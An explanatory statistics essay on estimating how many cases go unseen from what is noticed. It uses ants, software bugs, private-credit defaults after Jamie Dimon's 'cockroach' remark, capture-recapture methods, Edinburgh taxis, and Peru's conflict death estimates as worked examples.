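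Suppose a floor of 20 tiles has ants on three adjacent tiles, with 3, 10 and 2 ants, and none elsewhere. The total is 15, and the patch averages five ants per tile. The householder starts with two random tiles. If both are empty, which happens 72 percent of the time, the estimate is zero. If one is in the patch, the householder finds all 15 ants and the estimate is 20 × (5 + 0) / 2 = 50. In the remaining 2 percent of searches, both tiles are in the patch and the estimate is 100. The estimates average exactly 15 over many searches, but none of them is close to 15.

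Meeden and Qureshi point out that the standard method gives zero whenever the first squares are all empty, so to be right on average it has to overestimate when the surveyor finds plenty. They instead use a prior under which few squares are likely to be occupied. For an area of 400 squares, its mean is about four occupied squares, compared with 20 for a flat prior on every number up to 40. In their simulations, this gave better estimates than the standard method. However, they left out samples with two or fewer occupied squares, such as a householder's discovery of ants on one tile, because they believe that no sensible estimate is possible from such samples without more information about the species.

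### A stray or a colony

A householder who sees one ant often wants to know whether it wandered in alone or belongs to a colony, which is a simpler question than how many ants there are. Suppose that before the search there is a 5 percent chance that the kitchen has a colony of 200 ants and a 95 percent chance that it has a single stray. The householder sees each ant with probability p = 0.02, independently of the others.

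If a colony has 200 ants and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being seen, an observer would see four on average. The chance of missing all 200 is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8 percent, so the chance of seeing at least one is 98.2 percent. The chance of seeing exactly one is 200 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹⁹, or 7.2 percent. If there is only a single stray ant, the chance of seeing it is 2 percent.

| What the householder learns | Chance if there is a colony | Chance if there is a stray | Probability of a colony afterwards |
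|---|---|---|---|
| There were no ants in view | 1.8% | 98% | 0.1% |
| There was exactly one | 7.2% | 2% | 16% |
| There was at least one | 98.2% | 2% | 72% |
| There were two or more | 91% | 0 | 100% |

For "at least one", the colony's figure is 0.05 × 0.982 = 0.049 and the stray's is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, so the colony's share of the total is 72 percent. For "exactly one", the colony's figure falls to 0.05 × 0.072 = 0.0036 while the stray's is still 0.019, so the colony's share falls to 16 percent.

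The chance of a colony is 72 percent if the householder knows that the flatmate saw at least one ant, but 16 percent if the householder knows it was exactly one. A note saying that there were ants in the kitchen, without a number, tells the householder only "at least one". The flatmate may have seen one ant or six, and a colony would usually show several. "Exactly one" rules out the larger counts, which were most of the evidence for a colony. The 72 percent is an average of two cases. About a third of the time the flatmate saw a single ant, and the chance of a colony is 16 percent. The rest of the time the flatmate saw more than one, and a colony is certain.

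The time spent looking matters for the same reason. Suppose that each ant's chance of coming into view is spread evenly over a ten-minute search. If an ant appears as soon as the householder walks in, the probability of a colony rises to 91 percent, because 200 ants are 200 times as likely as one to produce an ant at that moment. If no second ant appears, the probability falls to 59 percent after five minutes and 16 percent after ten. People tend to repeat the saying in the first few seconds, when it is most convincing, but a householder can get a much better answer with very little effort by continuing to look.

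A 16 percent chance of a colony is still about three times the householder's initial 5 percent. The average number of unseen ants is about 32 (16 percent of 199), even though the most likely number is zero. Someone deciding whether to put down bait may care more about the 16 percent than about the most likely case.

The example simplifies a real kitchen in two ways. Two strays can arrive on the same day, so a second ant would not make a colony certain. If a colony sends out one or two scouts before the rest follow, the ants do not appear independently, and a lone ant after a full search is less reassuring than the 16 percent suggests.

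### Do errors in software cluster?

Programmers have their own version of the saying. Glenford Myers, who wrote on software testing, claimed that errors cluster, so testers who find some in one part of a program should expect more there. If he was right, some parts of a program have far more errors than others, much as some kitchens have many ants and others have none.

A post on veselin.blog calls a similar idea the "Single Cockroach Rule". Under this rule, one bug report about a newly launched feature probably means the feature is completely broken, because most users work around a problem and contact support only as a last resort. The blogger admits that this fits the definition of a hasty generalization, but defends it based on long experience, without giving data.

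The argument about silent users is right that p is low, but it leaves out how long the support team has been waiting. Suppose the feature has 200 users, and 2 percent of those who hit a problem report it within a week. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the feature fails for everyone and a 95 percent chance that it fails for one person with an unusual setup. These are the same numbers as for the colony and the stray. One report in the first minute after launch makes a general failure 91 percent likely, but if that is still the only report after a week, the probability falls to 16 percent.

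The usual evidence for clustering is a rule of thumb that 20 percent of a program contains 80 percent of the mistakes. The Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data, points out that the 20 percent commonly refers to methods (named blocks of code that each do one job), not lines, and that methods vary greatly in length. It therefore calculates how many methods would have no reported mistakes if every statement were equally likely to contain one. In the simpler of its two models, the chance that the next reported mistake is in a particular method is proportional to the method's length.

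A list of faults by method can look strongly clustered even when every line is equally likely to be faulty. Suppose a program has 10,000 lines and users report 100 faults. A 10-line method has no reported faults with probability (1 − 10/10,000)¹⁰⁰, or 90 percent. A 500-line method has none with probability (1 − 500/10,000)¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, and has five on average.

Myers's advice would still work for a tester who, like the newcomer, didn't know how long the methods were. A method with three known faults is probably long, and a long method probably has more faults. A tester who can see the lengths is like the long-standing tenant. If mistakes are evenly scattered, the faults found so far add nothing to what that tester already knows.

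Mistakes may not be evenly scattered, though. Victor Basili and Barry Perricone studied errors in real software in *Software Errors and Complexity* (1984). Their main surprise, quoted in yegor256's lecture slides *Defects Density*, was that larger modules (separate units of a program) were less error-prone than small ones, even though they were more complex. This counts against the assumption that every statement is equally risky, but it doesn't show that Myers was right. If large modules have fewer errors per line, errors are spread more evenly between modules than length alone would suggest, rather than clustered in the big ones.

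Known errors are also flawed evidence of clustering, because testers who find an error often search the surrounding code more carefully, just as the surveyor searches the squares around an occupied one. The known errors would then cluster even if the errors in the program did not. A fair test of Myers's claim would compare modules of similar length that had received similar testing, and check whether those with more errors early on also had more later. A tester still has good reason to look near a known error, since doing so takes little effort, but without such a comparison there is no reliable figure for how many more to expect.

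### Jamie Dimon's cockroach

Jamie Dimon's warning in October 2025 that there were "probably more" cockroaches is a better test, because the figures for the following year are public. He was talking about Tricolor, which lent money to car buyers with poor credit, and First Brands, which made replacement car parts. First Brands filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025 owing roughly $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *A Guide to the Fault Lines in the Credit Market* (2026). Its advisers and then federal prosecutors alleged fraud, and an indictment in January 2026 named its founders, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Private Credit Market*.

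Dimon was answering an analyst's question about Tricolor, whose bankruptcy had cost JPMorgan roughly $170 million, according to Axios' *Jamie Dimon warns about cracks in the consumer* (2025). Banking Dive reported that JPMorgan had lent nothing to First Brands. But the remark soon became a warning about private credit, loans that companies get from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. *Jamie Dimon issues private credit warning* (Edwards, 2025) reported that Dimon expected more bankruptcies like First Brands' if private credit went into a downturn.

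People who worked in private credit replied that the failures of Tricolor and First Brands were isolated cases of corporate fraud and denied that anything was wrong with the market as a whole, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *‘Cockroach’ fears overblown after Tricolor and First Brands fallout* (2025). They had an interest in saying so, since their business depends on investors' confidence.

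Taken literally, Dimon's remark was almost certain to be right. The rating agency Fitch was already tracking about 1,200 private credit borrowers in the US, and 5.2 percent had defaulted in the year to August 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Private Credit Default Rate Stays at 5.2% in August* (2025). That is around 60 companies in a year, before Dimon made his remark. More defaults were coming whether or not First Brands and Tricolor had failed, just as the first model predicts 19 unseen ants after any count. It is more useful to ask whether there were more defaults than people already had reason to expect.

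By one measure, there were somewhat more defaults. Bloomberg's *US Private Credit Defaults Hit New Record of 6% in April* (2026) reported that Fitch's default rate reached 6 percent in the year to April 2026, the highest since the series began in August 2024. Of the 99 defaults, 81 were by companies defaulting for the first time. The increase from 5.2 to 6 percent, about a seventh, is real but far smaller than the comparison to an ant infestation suggests.

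Another rating agency found an improvement at about the same time. KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026) covered 2,481 medium-sized companies that together had more than $1 trillion of private loans. The share that were in default, or probably would have been without substantial help from their owners or lenders, fell by 0.8 percentage points to 3.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the first fall since the third quarter of 2024. The two agencies follow different companies and define default differently, so one agency's default rate could rise while the other's fell, and a change of less than one percentage point in either rate is weak evidence about the whole market.

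The definition matters even more for anyone worried about losses. More than half of the defaults in Fitch's 6 percent came from borrowers that put off interest payments or began paying interest by taking on more debt, and their lenders may still get their money back. In a separate group of companies that Fitch rates privately, the default rate in 2025 was well above the 4.5 percent for large loans shared among many investors. Even so, lenders with first claim on the borrower's assets recovered everything in six of the eight settled cases and an estimated 70 to 90 percent in the other two, according to GlobeSt's *Private Credit Defaults Surge to New High, Fitch Reports* (2026). Eight cases are very few, and the worst defaults may take the longest to settle.

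Loan losses at US banks barely changed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) publishes a quarterly net charge-off rate, which is the share of loans that banks give up on, minus what they recover, expressed as an annual rate.

| Quarter | Net charge-off rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.61% | FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2025) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.63% | FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Quarterly Banking Profile* |
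| First quarter of 2026 | 0.59% | FDIC's *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026) |

The rate fell again in the second quarter of 2026, as did the share of loans on which borrowers had fallen behind, according to FDIC (2026) figures released that August. JPMorgan's charge for expected credit losses was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but its total reserve against them grew, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan (JPM) Reserves for Losses That Have Not Arrived* (2026). In the third quarter, banks set aside 6.9 percent more for credit losses, but the FDIC's list of problem banks was down to 39, from 47 in an earlier report, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026).

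These bank figures are good evidence that the two failures did not signal a wave of bad loans at banks. They are much weaker evidence about private credit, where the first losses fall on the funds and their investors. They also average over every kind of loan. At the end of 2025, the late-payment rate for all loans was below its pre-pandemic average, but the rate for car loans, the type closest to Tricolor's business, was well above its own.

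The strongest version of Dimon's warning was about hidden fraud, and default rates are a poor way to count frauds. A fraudulent borrower can keep paying interest for years, so p may be tiny until the money runs out. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, groups the collapse of Market Financial Solutions, a British company, with the first two, but three cases in different businesses are too few to show whether they form a cluster or are isolated. Dimon's expectation of more bankruptcies also depended on a downturn. At the end of November 2026, EconoTimes reported that none of four US recession gauges was signalling a recession, so the conditions most likely to expose hidden fraud had not yet arrived.

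## How can the chance of noticing a case be measured?

Nobody knows what share of frauds is discovered, and a householder who glances around a real kitchen doesn't know p either. The number of ants seen isn't enough to work it out, since three ants could be a tenth of 30 or a hundredth of 300.

To estimate p, the chance of noticing an ant, the searcher needs some ants that are certainly in the kitchen, whether or not the search finds them. The searcher can plant these ants or mark some real ones during an earlier search. The estimate is the share of them that the search finds.

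### Planting a known number

Suppose the householder scatters 20 dead ants around the kitchen and asks a flatmate to count every ant in sight. The flatmate finds five of the planted ants and three others. Five out of 20 makes p about 0.25, so the three others suggest 3 / 0.25 = 12 real ants. In general, if a search finds s of S planted cases along with n real ones,

estimated total = n × S / s

Twenty planted ants are too few to measure p well. The 95 percent confidence limits for p are 0.09 and 0.49, so seeing three real ants could mean a total of anywhere from six to 35. This range doesn't include the chance variation in how many real ants are seen.

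Statisticians can estimate the chance of noticing a case by planting a known number of cases and counting how many are found, a method called plant-capture. *Conditionally Unbiased Estimation of Population Size Under Plant-Capture* (Ashbridge and Goudie, 2009) uses the standard version, which assumes that planted cases and real ones are equally easy to catch. The 1990 US census used planted people to check its count of the homeless, and several cities have done so since.

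In software, the technique is called error seeding. A programmer adds deliberate mistakes to a program, and testers who don't know which mistakes are deliberate look for errors of any kind. Suppose the programmer plants 50 errors and the testers find 40 of them, along with 60 real ones. Then p is 0.8, the estimated number of real errors is 75, and 15 are still to be found. If the testers were only half as good at finding real errors as planted ones, the total is 150 and 90 remain. Halving p here doubles the total, but it makes the number remaining, which is what the programmer wants to know, six times as large.

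Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. Real errors left when testing starts have survived the programmer's own checks, which usually remove the obvious ones. Someone who has to invent 50 errors in an afternoon will probably produce small slips, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. A real error may come from misunderstanding what the program is for, and a tester who shares the misunderstanding won't notice it. If planted errors are easier to find, p is too high and the estimated total is too low. But a programmer who enjoys hiding errors may put them in code that hardly ever runs, while some of the real ones crash the program on the first day. The estimated total is then too high.

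Planted ants have a further limitation. In the invented kitchen of 300 ants, a dead ant lying on the counter skips the first three of the six stages between the nest and the count. Its chance of being noticed, remembered and reported is 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.4. Using that as p, a householder with three reported ants would estimate a total of seven. This is about right for the ants in view, but it leaves out more than 290 others in the house. (Dead ants also keep still, which may make them harder to notice than live ones.)

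Nobody can plant frauds in real companies, although events that suddenly expose some firms to closer scrutiny can provide similar information.

### Searching twice

Marking real ants avoids the concern that planted ants may differ from real ones. Suppose the householder catches 50 ants, puts a dot of paint on each and lets them go. After the ants have mixed, a second search finds 40 ants, 10 of them marked. The second search found 10 of the 50 marked ants, so p, its chance of finding any given ant, is about 0.2. It found 40 ants in all, so the total is about 40 / 0.2 = 200.

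With M ants marked, C ants seen in the second search and R marked ants among them, the estimate is

estimated total = C / (R / M) = M × C / R

Biologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It is the simplest form of capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete searches. The householder doesn't need to know how thorough either search was. Bulow and Huggins used a longer version on the cockroaches in Iowa.

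The estimate tends to be slightly too high, because luck in the overlap does not balance out. If there are 200 ants, the overlap averages 10, but it could easily be 7 or 13. An overlap of 7 gives an estimate of 286, which is 86 too high, while an overlap of 13 gives 154, which is only 46 too low. An overlap of zero gives an infinite estimate. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

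estimated total = (M + 1)(C + 1) / (R + 1) − 1

For the painted ants, this gives 51 × 41 / 11 − 1, or about 189. If none of the 40 ants had paint, it would give 2,090, but it would be safer to report only a lower limit of about 700, because a smaller total would produce a sample with no painted ants less than 5 percent of the time.

Downey works through a real example with a small overlap. In 1996 and 1997, researchers in British Columbia and Alberta snagged grizzly bears' hair on barbed wire strung around a lure, and used DNA to tell the bears apart. They identified 23 bears in the first session and 19 in the second, including four from the first. The simple estimate is 109 bears and Chapman's is 95. With a flat prior from 50 to 500, Downey gets a posterior mean of 173, which falls to 138 if each bear had the same chance of leaving hair in both sessions. Four recaptures are too few to show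 whether 95 or 173 is closer to the true number.

Two searches can also replace error seeding. In an example Downey takes from a blog post by John D. Cook, one tester finds 20 bugs in a program, another finds 15, and three are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 3 = 100 bugs, of which the testers have found 32. The overlap also measures each tester's chance of noticing a bug. The first found three of the second's 15 bugs, or 20 percent, and the second found three of the first's 20, or 15 percent.

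### When the assumptions fail

The formula relies on four assumptions: no ants enter or leave the population between the searches, marks stay on and are read correctly, being caught once does not affect an ant's chance of being seen again, and every ant is equally easy to see. Violating an assumption raises the estimate if it makes the overlap too small and lowers it if it makes the overlap too large.

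The table shows average results for a kitchen that always has 200 ants. The householder marks 50, and the second search has p = 0.2 unless the table lists another value.

| What goes wrong | Ants seen in second search | Marked ants among them | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 10 | 200 |
| Half the ants leave and as many new ones arrive | 40 | 5 | 400 |
| Half the marks wear off | 40 | 5 | 400 |
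| The householder takes five unmarked ants for marked ones | 40 | 15 | 133 |
| Marked ants come back for the bait, so their p is 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 125 |
| Marked ants avoid the counter, so their p is 0.1 | 35 | 5 | 350 |

If ants leave but none arrive, and marked ants are as likely to leave as the rest, the share with marks stays the same. The estimate is then right for the day of the first search but too high for the day of the second. If ants only arrive, the newcomers lower the share with marks, and the estimate is right for the second day but too high for the first. When both happen, as in the table, the estimate is too high for both days.

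It is hard to tell from the data alone whether a population was closed. Otis et al., in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data*, applied a test for this to an experiment in which researchers put 135 wild cottontail rabbits in a rabbit-proof enclosure and trapped them for 18 nights. The test suggested that rabbits were coming or going, even though the fence prevented this. Otis et al. attributed the result to smaller catches towards the end. Their test also tends to give the same result when animals learn to avoid traps as when they leave. A searcher therefore needs some other reason to believe the population was closed, such as a fence or a short gap between searches.

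Misread marks are a common problem in traffic surveys. If observers at two points on a road write down only part of each licence plate, two different cars can be recorded as the same car. This error, which Clegg set out to correct, inflates the overlap between the two lists and makes the estimated number of vehicles too low.

### Bold ants and shy ants

Unequal chances usually do the most damage, because they are so common and so easy to overlook. Suppose a kitchen has 100 bold ants, each with a 0.5 chance of being seen in any search, and 100 shy ants, each with a 0.1 chance. On average, the first search marks 50 bold ants and 10 shy ones. The second search also finds 50 bold ants and 10 shy ones. Half of the 50 marked bold ants turn up again, as does one of the 10 marked shy ants, so the overlap is 26. The estimate is

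60 × 60 / 26 ≈ 138

There are actually 200 ants. The mistake is using marked ants to measure p for all the ants. Bold ants make up half the population but five-sixths of the marked ants, so the second search finds 43 percent of the marked ants but only 30 percent of the whole population.

If each ant's chance is the same in both searches, and one search has no effect on the next, the general formula is

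average estimate ≈ N / (1 + variance of p / (mean of p)²)

Here the mean of p is 0.3 and its variance is 0.04, so the estimate is 200 / 1.44, which is again about 138. The proportional error does not shrink as the numbers grow. A kitchen with 2,000 ants in the same proportions would give an estimate of about 1,385, and the interval around this wrong estimate would be narrower relative to the estimate.

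A different kind of second search can remove the error. If every ant has a 0.3 chance of being seen in the second search, perhaps because the householder checks random tiles instead of watching the counter, 18 ants are seen in both searches and the estimate is 60 × 60 / 18 = 200. *A Regression Method for Mark-Recapture Estimation* makes this point more generally.

That 1970 paper notes that unequal chances cause no bias when the methods of marking and recapturing are statistically independent. A different second method can also give a worse estimate than repeating the first. For example, if the householder searches again at night, when the shy ants come out and the bold ones rest, the two groups' chances of being seen swap. The overlap then falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 360.

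Another remedy is to estimate each group separately. This gives 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 for the bold ants and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100 for the shy ants, which add up to the right total. But the estimate for the shy ants depends on a single recapture. If two had been recaptured by chance, the estimate would have halved, and if none had, it could not have been calculated.

### Edinburgh's taxis

In 1973, A. D. Carothers published a test of these methods that used Edinburgh's taxis, about 420 of them, in place of animals. Observers can recognise taxis without marking them, and recording a taxi does not make it harder to find later. Otis et al. were also reasonably sure that the population was closed. The main assumption left to test was that every taxi had the same chance of being seen.

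In one of Carothers's two designs, observers kept to fixed stations around the city for ten days. They saw 48 taxis on the first day and 52 on the second, including 10 seen on both days, which gives a two-search estimate of 250 when the true total was 420. If all the taxis were equally easy to see, an overlap of 10 or more would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time, so two days of sightings cannot show whether the estimate was low by chance or because some taxis were easier to see than others.

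All ten days together are more informative. The observers made 475 sightings of 241 different taxis. If every taxi has the same chance p of being seen each day, then p = 47.5 / N, and the expected number of different taxis is

N × [1 − (1 − 47.5 / N)¹⁰]

This equals 241 when N is about 289, an estimate almost a third below the true total. The fixed stations probably contributed to the error, because a taxi whose usual route passes one tends to be seen there repeatedly.

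The other design produced 500 sightings of 283 taxis. *Coverage-Adjusted Estimators for Mark-Recapture in Heterogeneous Populations* (Ashbridge and Goudie, 2000) reports an equal-chance estimate of 368, with a standard error of about 15. The true total is more than three standard errors higher, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) reports Carothers's finding that even choosing new random locations on each occasion did not give every taxi an equal chance of being seen. The standard equal-chance estimate was also too low for the penned rabbits, at 96 for a population of 135.

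The problem was hard to detect from the data. When Otis et al. tested the fixed-station sightings for uneven chances, the result was significant only at the 10 percent level, which many researchers would treat as inconclusive. They still used a method that allows for uneven chances, based on how many taxis the observers saw once, twice, three times and so on. It gave an estimate of 365, with a 95 percent interval of 325 to 406. This was much better than 289, but the interval still did not include the true total of 420.

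Other methods do not reliably solve the problem. On the data from the second design, the alternative methods that Ashbridge and Goudie compared gave estimates ranging from 343 to 504. The best estimate was within four taxis of the true total, but no one could have identified it as the best without already knowing the total. When some cases are more likely to be seen than others, it can be impossible to determine the total from such data.

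Chao tried two of these methods on 14 smaller sets of the taxi data, each covering five sampling occasions. The older method's 95 percent intervals included 420 in only one set. The intervals from the recommended version of Chao's own method included 420 in 13 sets, but some were too wide to be much use, such as one that ran from 323 to 1,626.

### Lists of names

When the cases are people, a name on a list can take the place of a mark. The estimate is again the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of people on both. Matching the names correctly is as important as reading the marks correctly. If a clerk misses that two spellings refer to one person, the count of people on both lists will be too low and the estimate too high.

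Downey gives the figures for a hepatitis outbreak in and around a college in northern Taiwan in 1995. Blood tests identified 135 cases, hospitals reported 122 and questionnaires turned up 126. Together the lists named 271 different people. The three possible pairs of lists give similar totals:

| Lists | People on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests and hospitals | 49 | 336 |
| Blood tests and questionnaires | 45 | 378 |
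| Hospitals and questionnaires | 46 | 334 |

The agreement may be misleading, because the same kinds of people may be easy to find for all three lists. A third list makes it possible to check this. Of the 126 people on the questionnaire list, 45 were also on the blood-test list and 46 on the hospital list. If those two lists were independent, about 45 × 46 / 126 = 16 of the 126 people should have been on both, but 28 were. People on one list were therefore unusually likely to be on the other, so the estimate of 336 is probably too low.

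Statisticians can build this dependence into a model. The simplest models add a term for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than they would if they were independent. But statisticians still have to assume that the pattern among people on the lists also holds for people on none of them, and the lists can't be used to check that assumption.

### Deaths in Peru's internal conflict

Between 1980 and 2000, Peru's government fought Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Before the country set up a Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the usual estimates of the dead ranged from 23,000 to 35,000. The commission estimated 69,280, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 61,007 to 77,552. *How many Peruvians have died?* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003) explains how this estimate was calculated.

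Ball and colleagues started with six databases of victims. Two teams matched the names independently, allowing for variant spellings of indigenous surnames such as Llanque and Yanque, and agreed on 94 percent of their decisions. To get enough overlap, Ball and colleagues pooled four of the smaller databases, leaving three lists: the commission's own testimonies, the national ombudsman's records, and the pooled list, which came mostly from human rights groups. Together, the lists contained 24,692 different victims. Ball and colleagues attributed an estimated 46 percent of all deaths to Shining Path, 30 percent to the state and 24 percent to others, including unidentified perpetrators.

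The estimate for Shining Path was the difficult one because human rights groups had concentrated on abuses by the state, and Shining Path's victims rarely appeared on any list except the commission's. The table combines the other two lists into one.

| Perpetrator | Victims on the commission's list | Victims on another list | Victims on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 6,253 | 7,676 | 2,365 |
| Shining Path | 8,955 | 475 | 187 |

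Deaths were much more likely to be listed in some places than in others, so the commission's statisticians divided the country into 59 regions and made a separate estimate for each. On average, only three Shining Path victims per region appeared on more than one list, the same problem as with the single recaptured shy ant. The statisticians therefore estimated the total number of victims of the state and Shining Path, then subtracted their estimate of the state's victims to get Shining Path's.

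A simplified calculation for the whole country shows the effect of this. For the two groups together, the estimate is 15,208 × 8,151 / 2,552, or about 48,600 deaths. Subtracting the state's estimate of about 20,300 leaves about 28,300 for Shining Path. Using only Shining Path's row gives 8,955 × 475 / 187, or about 22,700. The results differ because nearly all the people on the other lists were victims of the state. The commission had recorded 31 percent of the people on those lists, and subtraction in effect assumes that it also recorded about 31 percent of Shining Path's victims. Shining Path's row suggests 39 percent, but that figure is based on only 475 people, who may not have been typical.

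Rendón's *Capturing Correctly* (2019) objected to combining the perpetrators. It used direct estimates instead, put the total at about 48,000, and attributed a much larger share to the state. According to Ball's *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*, only nine of the 59 regions had enough data for direct estimates, so Rendón extended their results to the other 50.

The commission and Rendón disagree about how to estimate the number of Shining Path's victims where the lists of them hardly overlap. The commission assumed that the state's victims in a region could show how thoroughly the lists covered Shining Path's victims there. Rendón assumed that Shining Path's victims in nine regions could stand in for those in the other 50. His assumption is risky because a region qualified only if its lists overlapped enough, and a large overlap also lowers the estimate.

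Manrique-Vallier and Ball, who had both worked on the commission's estimate, replied in *Reality and risk* (2019) that this selection biased Rendón's results. Their more striking argument relied on a government survey published in 2006, which had recorded many more of Shining Path's victims. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Ball works, used statistical methods to assign a perpetrator to records without one. Its report, *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), counts 6,294 Shining Path victims only in the 2003 data, 9,002 only in the survey and 4,340 in both. That makes 19,636 documented victims, more than the 18,341 that Rendón estimated for documented and undocumented victims together.

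This is strong evidence that his figure for Shining Path was too low, but it does not rule out his whole interval of 15,637 to 21,045. If the true total were at the top of that range, only about 1,400 of Shining Path's victims would be missing from the lists after 20 years of fighting, much of it in remote areas. The argument also depends on accurate matching. If the teams had overlooked about 1,300 people who were in both sources, the documented total would fall to Rendón's estimate. HRDAG considers that many errors unlikely, because its matching was aggressive enough to find 619 duplicates that the survey's own staff had missed.

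The two-list formula applied to the same figures gives about 32,700 Shining Path victims, close to the commission's 31,331. HRDAG warns against relying on this, because the sources were not independent and some victims were easier to document than others. The count also does not rule out Rendón's overall total of 48,000, since all the sources together name only about 35,000 victims of any perpetrator.

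Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, used the survey to make a new estimate. They acknowledged that pooling four databases in 2003 had relied on an untestable assumption. This time they kept up to seven lists separate and could estimate Shining Path's victims directly. Their conservative estimate was 58,234 deaths and their more liberal one was 65,958, both below the commission's figure. They again found that Shining Path had killed more people than the state.

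In the researchers' earlier trial runs, the estimated total depended heavily on how they divided the victims by region. It was 80,562 with no division, 64,212 with 12 regions, and 59,900 with 26. To avoid choosing regions that gave a convenient answer, two of the three researchers ran the calculations while the third drew the boundaries without seeing the results. Even so, the 95 percent interval for the conservative total ends at 61,289, just below the start of the interval for the liberal total at 61,462. Each interval accounts only for chance within one model, and the choice of model is a larger source of uncertainty.

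## What can be said when the chance of noticing is unknown or uneven?

Most people who see three ants have neither planted nor marked any, so they have to guess p. Suppose the householder thinks the look around the kitchen was equally likely to have been poor, with p = 0.02, or fairly good, with p = 0.18. Dividing three by the average, 0.10, gives 30 ants, which is much too low.

### Averaging over a guess

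If p is 0.02, the simple estimate is 3 / 0.02 = 150 ants. If p is 0.18, it is 3 / 0.18, or about 17. With the 1/N prior, these are also the posterior means. Under that prior, seeing three ants doesn't favour either value of p, because a poor search of a large infestation explains the count as well as a good search of a small one. The expected total is therefore

(150 + 16.7) / 2 ≈ 83 ants

The shortcut fails because the total depends on 1/p. This multiplier is 50 for the poor search and 5.6 for the good one, an average of 27.8, but the shortcut uses 1/0.10, which is 10. Unless p is known exactly, the average of 1/p is more than 1 divided by the average p, because 1/p rises faster as p falls. Lowering p from 0.18 to 0.17 adds one ant to the estimate, but lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 150. The poor search contributes 75 of the 83 ants, so the answer depends almost entirely on how bad the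 householder thinks a bad search could be.

A guess spread evenly over a range has the same weakness. If p could be anything from 0.01 to 0.2, the expected total is 47 ants. Extending the range down to 0.001 raises the expected total to 80, and extending the range to zero makes the total infinite, although the average p stays close to 0.1. The median total barely changes, so it is a safer summary when p might be tiny.

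The prior for the total also matters more than when p was known. The table uses the same two values of p and the same three ants. Its last row uses the pest controller's invented records of other kitchens.

| Prior for the total | Probability that the search was poor, after seeing three ants | Mean total |
|---|---|---|
| 1/N | 50% | 83 |
| Flat | 90% | 181 |
| Pest controller's records | 26% | 45 |

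A flat prior favours large totals, and a large total with only three sightings implies a poor search. The records suggest a better search, since most kitchens had 20 ants and a poor search would rarely find three of them. Good information about totals can therefore partly make up for not knowing p. But with p unknown, the records leave a 10 percent chance of 200 ants, compared with under 1 percent when the householder knew that p was 0.05.

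For someone with no idea of p at all, Raftery (1987), in *Inference for the Binomial N parameter*, made every value from 0 to 1 equally likely and kept the 1/N prior. A single count n then gives

P(N | n) = n / [N(N + 1)]

for every total from n upwards. With three ants, the chance that the total is at least m works out at 3/m. That is 50 percent for six ants, 5 percent for 60 and 1 percent for 300. The median is about twice the count, and the mean is infinite. Harold Jeffreys had reached the same answer for the number of bus lines in a town after seeing the number on one bus, and thought it intuitively reasonable.

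Assuming that every value of p is equally likely is less reasonable for ants. It implies even odds that a householder who glanced at the counter saw more than half the ants in the house, which is implausible.

### Counting again and again

Several counts of the same kitchen might separate N from p. If the kitchen always has N ants and each evening's search has the same p, the counts have a mean of Np and a variance of Np(1 − p). The variance divided by the mean is 1 − p. A search that finds most of the ants finds nearly the same number every time, while the counts from a poor search vary almost as much as a Poisson distribution. Solving for the total gives

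N = mean² / (mean − variance)

This is the method of moments, which J. B. S. Haldane proposed for the problem in 1942. Its weakness is that it subtracts the variance from the mean, so a small error in the variance can change the estimate greatly. If the counts average three, a variance of 2.4 implies 15 ants and a variance of 2.97 implies 300. With k counts, the ratio of variance to mean has a standard error of about √(2/k). Separating these two cases, whose ratios are 0.80 and 0.99, by two standard errors would take about 220 evenings, and no ant could arrive or leave during that time.

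*A comparison of n-estimators for the binomial distribution* (Olkin, Petkau and Zidek, 1981) gives an example of the instability. Five counts of 16, 18, 22, 25 and 27 have a mean of 21.6 and a variance of 17.04, so the formula estimates a total of 102. Changing the 27 to 28 raises the variance to 19.36, which nearly halves the difference between mean and variance and raises the estimate to 195.

Choosing the total with the highest likelihood does not help. That estimate rises from 99 to 191 in *The Olkin-Petkau-Zidek example of MLE fragility*, a worked computer exercise, and to 190 in Bugera's hand calculation in *STA6934. Problem 1.18*. The exercise also simulated 100,000 new sets of five counts from a population of 99. Nearly a quarter of them gave an infinite estimate, which happens when the counts vary too much for any finite total to fit best. The middle 95 percent of the other estimates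 ranged from 24 to about 520.

No formula can be right on average for every total when p, the chance of noticing each ant, is unknown. DasGupta and Rubin (2004) proved this with a short argument in *Estimation of Binomial Parameters when Both n, p are Unknown*. When p is close to zero, the searches almost always find nothing, so the average estimate is close to whatever number the formula gives for that result. That number would have to be 1 if there were one ant and 2 if there were two, but the formula can give only one number for the same result.

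R. A. Fisher thought the problem uninteresting, because with enough counts the largest one is certain to equal N. DasGupta and Rubin worked out how many counts would be needed. With 100 ants and p = 0.3, it takes 31,500 counts to have a 50% chance that the largest is at least 50.

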